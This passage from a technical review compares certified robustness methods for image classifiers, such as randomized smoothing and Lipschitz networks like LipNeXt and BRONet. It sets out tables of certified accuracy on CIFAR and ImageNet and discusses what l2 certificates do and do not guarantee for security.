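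Pretraining explains little of smoothing's lead. The classifier in the third column was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of photographs, before Carlini and colleagues adapted it to CIFAR-10. The version without outside data is still 7 to 12 points ahead of the deterministic network at radii 0.25 and 0.5, even though the deterministic network had some outside help in filtering its synthetic training data. Model size does not explain the gap either, since the CIFAR-only smoothing system has about 86 million parameters and the deterministic network has about 83 million.

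### ImageNet at radius 1

The gap is much wider on ImageNet. The clean accuracies in the table belong to the networks that gave the results at radius 1.

| Method | Year | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a ResNet-50 | 2019 | 49% | 37% | 57% |
| Denoised smoothing | 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| Denoised smoothing with 40 votes per copy | 2022 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 80.2% |
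| Denoised smoothing with a fine-tuned classifier | 2024 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 77.0% |
| LipNeXt, deterministic | 2026 | not reported | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The second row is Carlini and colleagues' system, the third is DensePure, and the fourth comes from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024). The smoothing figures are not strictly comparable with one another. When Xiao and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' system, they got 59.8% at radius 1 instead of the published 54.3%, so part of DensePure's lead over the published figure may come from the choice of test images.

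The best smoothing result in the table is three times as high as LipNeXt's, a gap too large for such effects to explain. LipNeXt has about two billion parameters, more than twice the denoising systems' 857 million. But it was trained only on ImageNet's training images, while the classifier in the second and third rows was also trained on a larger collection. Hu and colleagues leave training on such collections to future work.

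More data would probably help LipNeXt, but the lack of it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 2019 ResNet-50 also used no outside data and certified 37%. Later smoothing methods reached about 45% without outside data.

Smoothing is also well ahead at LipNeXt's smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. The system of Carlini and colleagues certifies 71.1% at radius 0.5, so it must certify at least that much at 36/255.

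Image size affects the two methods differently. At radius 1, denoised smoothing does better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 (54.3% against 35.5%), while the deterministic results fall from 35.1% on CIFAR-10 to 22.4% on ImageNet. Smoothing may benefit from higher resolution, according to Cohen and colleagues, because averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. A larger image can therefore tolerate a larger σ. A Lipschitz network could in principle use the same redundancy, but on ImageNet it also has to keep wide margins over 999 other classes.

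### Bound propagation and complete verification

Some methods prove robustness for networks with large Lipschitz constants. A complete verifier takes a network, an image and a radius, and either proves that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction or finds one that does. Repeating the check at different radii narrows down the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

As with the exact Lipschitz constant, the difficulty is the number of on-off patterns the ReLU units can take, here within the ball. Solvers rule out many patterns without checking each one, but Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods could handle at most about 100,000 activations, and only in networks trained in a way that reduced their ability to fit data.

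Bound propagation is faster but incomplete. The simplest version gives every pixel value an interval and calculates an interval for each unit, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the prediction is robust. The intervals quickly become too wide because they ignore how units depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and two hidden units compute x and −x, their sum is always zero, but interval arithmetic only limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. Other versions track linear relations between units, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

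In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no deterministic certification method that worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Most results were for images of CIFAR size or smaller. In 2025, Sun and colleagues still described deterministic methods as scaling poorly to large models.

Much of this work uses the l∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any single pixel value, because intervals exactly describe the set of images within a given l∞ distance. Salman and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255. Interval bound propagation certified 50.0% of images, and a method by Wong and Kolter certified 53.9% with a single network. Smoothing certified 68.2%, although its guarantee was for the l2 norm.

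Dividing an l2 certificate's radius by the square root of the number of pixel values gives an l∞ certificate. This square root is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. An l2 radius of 0.435 covers an l∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but covering even 1/255 on ImageNet requires an l2 radius of 1.52. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 22.4% at the smaller l2 radius of 1.

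## What the reported accuracies on CIFAR and ImageNet establish

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 rose from 58.4% with GloRo in 2021 to 81.7% with LipNeXt in 2026. On ImageNet, it rose from 35.0% in 2023 to 41.2% in 2026 at the same radius. The table gives the main deterministic results with their clean accuracies. CHORD LiResNet is the 2024 version of LiResNet with extra dense layers.

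| Dataset and radius | Network | Parameters (millions) | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo (2021) | 2 | no | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LiResNet (2023) | 49 | no | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LiResNet (2023) | 49 | yes | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CHORD LiResNet (2024) | 83 | yes | 87.0% | 78.1% |
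| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 68 | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 68 | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 512 | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | LiResNet (2023) | 49 | no | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CHORD LiResNet (2024) | 83 | yes | 62.1% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 68 | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% |
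| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | no | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 512 | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo (2021) | 2 | no | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | LiResNet (2023) | 49 | no | 44.6% | 30.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | CHORD LiResNet (2024) | 83 or 133 | yes | 48.4% | 37.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 75 | no | 41.2% | 29.0% |
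| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | no | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LiResNet (2023) | 86 | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | CHORD LiResNet (2024) | 83 or 98 | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 86 | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 86 | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 1,000 | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
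| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 2,000 | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet (2023) | 51 | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 1,000 | no | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 2,000 | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt is the newest architecture in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues. They decline to rank the layer constructions because the best choice depends on available memory, the architecture and the radius.

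### LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt beats earlier Lipschitz networks by 3 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and by 8 points at radius 1. The 3-point lead is over CHORD LiResNet. BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and was trained with synthetic images, reaches 40.7% at the smaller radius, half a point below the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt and slightly above the one-billion-parameter version. With 50,000 test images, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and different random seeds add more variation.

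LipNeXt's lead over BRONet in certified accuracy widens to 3.6 points when BRONet is trained without synthetic images. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is almost 5 points higher than BRONet's even when BRONet is trained with them. Synthetic images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3.1 points and might do as much for LipNeXt, but Hu and colleagues did not try this on ImageNet.

The two groups also chose training radii differently. Lai and colleagues trained one BRONet with a target radius of 72/255 and reported certified accuracies of 40.7% at 36/255, 30.3% at 72/255 and 21.6% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each test radius, with a training radius of up to 1.5 times the test radius. For the 36/255 test, that is at most 54/255, a less demanding target than BRONet's. This may explain part of LipNeXt's higher clean accuracy.

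LipNeXt uses a separate network for each radius, so its best figures come from different networks. The network that certifies 22.4% of images at radius 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, 16 points below LipNeXt's best of 57.0%. That network must also certify at least 22.4% at any smaller radius, which is above BRONet's 21.6% at 108/255.

At radius 1, the comparison includes only one earlier result, from LiResNet, which has about a fortieth of LipNeXt's parameters. In the scaling tests on 400 ImageNet classes, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 7 points lower with 64 million parameters than with one billion, so much of its 8-point lead over LiResNet is probably due to size. Comparing LipNeXt with a BRONet trained for radius 1 would be a better test of the architecture.

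### Different figures for the same network

Papers often report different figures for the same baseline. The *Recipe* paper reports a certified accuracy of 58.4% for GloRo on CIFAR-10, while the LiResNet paper reports 60.0%. The LiResNet paper lists 86 million parameters for the ImageNet version of its model, while the LipNeXt paper lists 51 million.

The choice of baseline result can change which network appears to be ahead. On CIFAR-100 with synthetic images, BRONet's 49.1% beats the 48.4% that Lai and colleagues got by retraining CHORD LiResNet, but is below the 50.1% reported in CHORD LiResNet's own paper. On Tiny-ImageNet without synthetic images, BRONet's 29.0% is well ahead of the 26.2% from their retrained CHORD LiResNet, but below the 30.6% that the simpler LiResNet of 2023 had already reached.

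Retraining a baseline under one's own settings is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of a new layer, but the settings can still suit one network better than another. The 2023 LiResNet was trained with radii of up to 72/255 because its designers reported results only at 36/255. Lai and colleagues trained for 108/255 because they also reported results at larger radii, which probably lowered accuracy somewhat at the smallest radius.

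The ranking also changes with the radius. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters has higher certified accuracy than the one with 64 million at radius 36/255, by 73.2% to 71.2%. At 108/255 the smaller network is ahead, by 45.9% to 43.3%, and the 2022 AOL network is ahead of both with 49.0%, although its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

### The radius in pixels

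A perturbation of size epsilon, spread evenly over an image's n values, changes each by epsilon/√n. The next table converts this into grey levels, the 255 steps between black and white in each colour channel.

| Dataset | Values per image | Even change at 36/255 | Even change at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | 3,072 | 0.65 levels | 4.6 levels |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 0.32 levels | 2.3 levels |
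| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.09 levels | 0.66 levels |

The values in a stored image can change only in steps of 1/255. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 36/255 can change up to 36² = 1,296 values by one step each, which is 42% of the values in a CIFAR image but less than 1% of those in an ImageNet image. A perturbation of size 1 can change up to 65,025 values in the same way, or 43% of those in an ImageNet image.

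A radius of 1 on ImageNet corresponds to about 36/255 on CIFAR, because a cropped ImageNet photograph is seven times as wide and seven times as high as a CIFAR image. Enlarging a CIFAR image to that size by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block repeats every change in a perturbation 49 times, which multiplies its ℓ2 norm by seven. A perturbation of norm 36/255 then has norm 0.99.

Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 32 × 32 image and shrinks every perturbation to at most a seventh of its size. If the rest of the network is 1-Lipschitz, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/7. A margin that certifies radius 1 on the photograph therefore certifies 1/7, or about 0.143, on the small image, which is almost exactly 36/255. Real networks need not discard detail in this way, but the calculation shows how much easier it is to certify 36/255 at the higher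 resolution.

For a comparison across datasets, the radius should grow with the image width. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are twice as wide as CIFAR's, the matching radius is 72/255. The LipNeXt networks trained without synthetic images then compare as follows:

| Dataset | Classes | Matching radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
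| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 72/255 | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The comparable ImageNet result is therefore 22.4%, not 41.2%. The two-billion-parameter network in the last row is eight times as large as the others and had far more training images. Much of the decline down the table is probably due to the larger number of classes, which lowers certified accuracy even on subsets of ImageNet.

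### Certificates and attacks

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The research groups measured both for CHORD LiResNet, which Hu and colleagues trained with synthetic images, and for a medium-sized BRONet, which Lai and colleagues trained without them. They used the AutoAttack suite for the attacks. Each cell of the table lists certified accuracy first and accuracy under attack second.

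| Network and dataset | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.1% to 82.3% | 66.6% to 76.4% | 53.5% to 69.6% |
| CHORD LiResNet, CIFAR-100 | 50.1% to 55.5% | 38.5% to 48.7% | 29.0% to 42.2% |
| CHORD LiResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 37.0% to 42.9% | 26.8% to 38.1% | 18.6% to 33.7% |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 69.9% to 76.1% | 55.3% to 69.7% | 40.4% to 62.6% |
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 | 40.0% to 47.3% | 28.7% to 41.0% | 19.4% to 35.5% |
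| BRONet, Tiny-ImageNet | 29.2% to 36.3% | 19.7% to 31.7% | 12.3% to 27.5% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is 4 to 7 points below the upper bound at a radius of 36/255 and 13 to 22 points below it at 108/255. Certified accuracy is therefore a fairly good estimate of these networks' robustness at 36/255 but a poor one at 108/255, where the upper bound on Tiny-ImageNet is about twice the lower bound.

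The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also be expressed as a distance. On CIFAR-10, CHORD LiResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 108/255 was 69.6%. Interpolating between its certified accuracies gives a radius of about 63/255 at which it certifies the same share of images. If AutoAttack found nearly every adversarial example, the certified radii are too small by a factor of about 1.7. For BRONet, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.

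A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant would close only part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, at most about half of it for the 2021 GloRo network. The rest comes from images near which the network's output changes less sharply than it does at its steepest point, or from attacks that failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

Hu and colleagues note that CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy exceeds the accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks under attack. On all three datasets, this is true at a radius of 36/255 but not at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, CHORD LiResNet certifies 78.1% at 36/255, while CPL classified 71.3% correctly under AutoAttack. At 108/255 it certifies 53.5%, while SLL classified 60.2% correctly under attack. The earlier networks were also trained without synthetic images.

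There are no published AutoAttack results for the ImageNet networks in the table, so clean accuracy is the only upper bound on their robust accuracy. For the larger LipNeXt, robust accuracy is between 41.2% and 57.0% at 36/255, and between 22.4% and 41.0% at radius 1. On the smaller datasets, accuracy under attack at 36/255 was roughly halfway between certified and clean accuracy. The same pattern on ImageNet would put LipNeXt near 49% at 36/255, but this is a guess. Attacking even a thousand test images would give a measured figure.

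### Changes that an l2 radius does not cover

A certificate covers every perturbation within its l2 radius and none outside it, and many harmless-looking changes fall outside. Brightening an entire ImageNet photograph by one grey level, which nobody would notice, has an l2 norm of 388/255, or 1.52, which is larger than any radius in the table of results. On CIFAR, the same change has a norm of 0.22, which exceeds the 36/255 (0.14) radius. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each and has a norm of 1.73.

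Small movements of the camera cause much larger changes in this norm. Suppose a photograph contains one vertical edge from top to bottom, where the brightness changes by 100 grey levels in all three colour channels. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel changes 672 values by 100 levels, a change with a norm of about 10. A slight rotation moves many edges in the same way. A sticker that covers 20 × 20 pixels, less than 1% of the photograph, and changes each value by 100 levels produces a change with a norm of 13.6.

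The certificate does not cover these altered images, so the network may well classify them all correctly. Data augmentation often makes networks tolerate shifts and changes in brightness, but evidence of this tolerance has to come from tests, because certified accuracy does not measure it. An attacker who can replace the image or put a real object in front of the camera is not limited to the small changes that the certificate covers.

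Perturbations bounded in the l∞ norm are a partial exception because an l2 certificate covers the small ones. Lai and colleagues used l∞ perturbations to attack their large BRONet, which has a clean accuracy of 81.6% on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, it classified 68.8% of images correctly, compared with 65.9% for STAPS, a network trained for certification in that norm. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 21.0%, while networks trained for that radius reach about 35%.

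The certified accuracies differ more than the accuracies under attack. STAPS certifies 62.7% of images at an l∞ radius of 2/255. On CIFAR, an l2 certificate needs a radius of 0.435 to cover the same perturbations. That is slightly more than 108/255, so BRONet's l2 certificates cover them for at most 42.5% of images. An l∞ perturbation of size 8/255 can have an l2 norm of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255.

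Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l∞ attacks of size 8/255, for a network with no certificate. Its designers trained it on attacked images, including 300 million synthetic ones. They predict from their scaling law that accuracy under attack will plateau at about 90%, and they estimate that reaching the plateau would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as they used.

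### Other images and wrong predictions

The Lipschitz bound holds for every input, so a certificate is equally valid for a blurred photograph, a drawing or random noise. Certified accuracy, however, depends on the test images, which come from the same collection as the training images. It can fall on photographs from elsewhere, because more of the certified predictions may be wrong or the margins may be smaller.

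Certified accuracy also doesn't measure how often certified predictions are wrong, which matters to a user who sees the certificate but not the true label. At a radius of 36/255, the larger LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of test images correctly, 41.2% with a certificate and 15.8% without. It misclassifies the other 43.0%. Some of these wrong predictions also have margins wide enough for a certificate, but the published tables do not report how many. If such certified errors made up 10% of the test set, about one certified prediction in five would be wrong.

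Certified networks also lose accuracy on unperturbed images. To filter synthetic images, Hu and colleagues used an ordinary classifier with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 86% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on Tiny-ImageNet. CHORD LiResNet's clean accuracies are 87.0%, 62.1% and 48.4%, which are 7, 24 and 34 points lower. The ordinary classifier was also pretrained on outside data, so robustness does not explain the whole gap. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 without such pretraining classifies about 76% of images correctly, compared with LipNeXt's 57.0% at the small radius and 41.0% at the large one.

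The largest version of LipNeXt nearly matches ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%, but it reaches only 63.6% on CIFAR-100. Whether this loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how often someone will try to alter images to fool the classifier. For a photo library, an ordinary classifier is the better choice.

### Labels that limit certified accuracy

A certified accuracy of 100% is also unlikely on ImageNet because some labels are wrong and some photographs show several objects but have only one label. A correct and robust prediction counts as a failure when the label is wrong, or when the model predicts "lamp" for a photograph of a desk and a lamp that is labeled "desk".

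Ordinary classifiers also lose accuracy on images that show two objects but have only one label, though they can often guess which object the label refers to. A tiny difference in scores is enough for a correct answer, but a certificate at radius 1 needs a margin of 1.41 if the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, and a network has good reason not to score either object that far above the other. Ambiguous labels therefore reduce certified accuracy more than clean accuracy, especially at large radii. Nobody has measured how much they limit the certified accuracy a network can reach.

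In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues suggest changing the certification goal. One option is robust top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the label is among the k highest-scoring classes. Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant K = 1 gives desk 0.60, lamp 0.58 and every other class at most 0.10. Desk leads lamp by only 0.02, so the usual certified radius is 0.014. But lamp leads every other class by at least 0.48, so desk and lamp are guaranteed to remain the top two classes within a radius of 0.34. Another option is robust segmentation, in which the network labels each part of the image separately.

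Top-k results would not be comparable with the figures in the results table, and a guarantee about two classes is weaker than one about a single class. But for photographs that show two objects, the two-class guarantee is closer to what a correct answer should be.

### Whether these certificates make a system secure

Mangal and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on LiResNet, argued in 2023 that certification against l2 and similar perturbations is still worthwhile. They regard such robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a classifier that changes its answer after an invisible change to the pixels is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. They also argue that certificates end the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with a better attack. They think there may be no fundamental conflict between accuracy, robustness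 and certifiability.

Robustness to small perturbations is a convincing minimum requirement for security. A model that fails at radius 1 on ImageNet has a serious weakness, because a perturbation of that size changes each value by less than one grey level on average. But passing is weak evidence of security, because a sticker or a small rotation can produce a perturbation ten times as large. Certification also ends the cycle of attacks and defences only for perturbations inside the radius.

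Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They wrote that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing among certification methods and that users may expect more from a "guaranteed" prediction than the guarantee covers.

A system computes the certified radius around the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose that radius is 1. If the attacker moved the original image by less than 1, the original would have received the same prediction, so the attack had no effect on it. If the attacker moved it by 5, the certificate is still valid but doesn't cover the original. A large enough perturbation can even move the image so far into the wrong class that the system certifies the wrong prediction.

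A certificate alone does not establish that the perturbation to an image is small, so the system needs other evidence. A known limit on sensor noise could provide it, as could a trusted copy of the image for comparison, although a system with a trusted copy could classify that copy instead. A public website that accepts any upload has no such limit, so an l2 certificate offers little protection there against a determined attacker.
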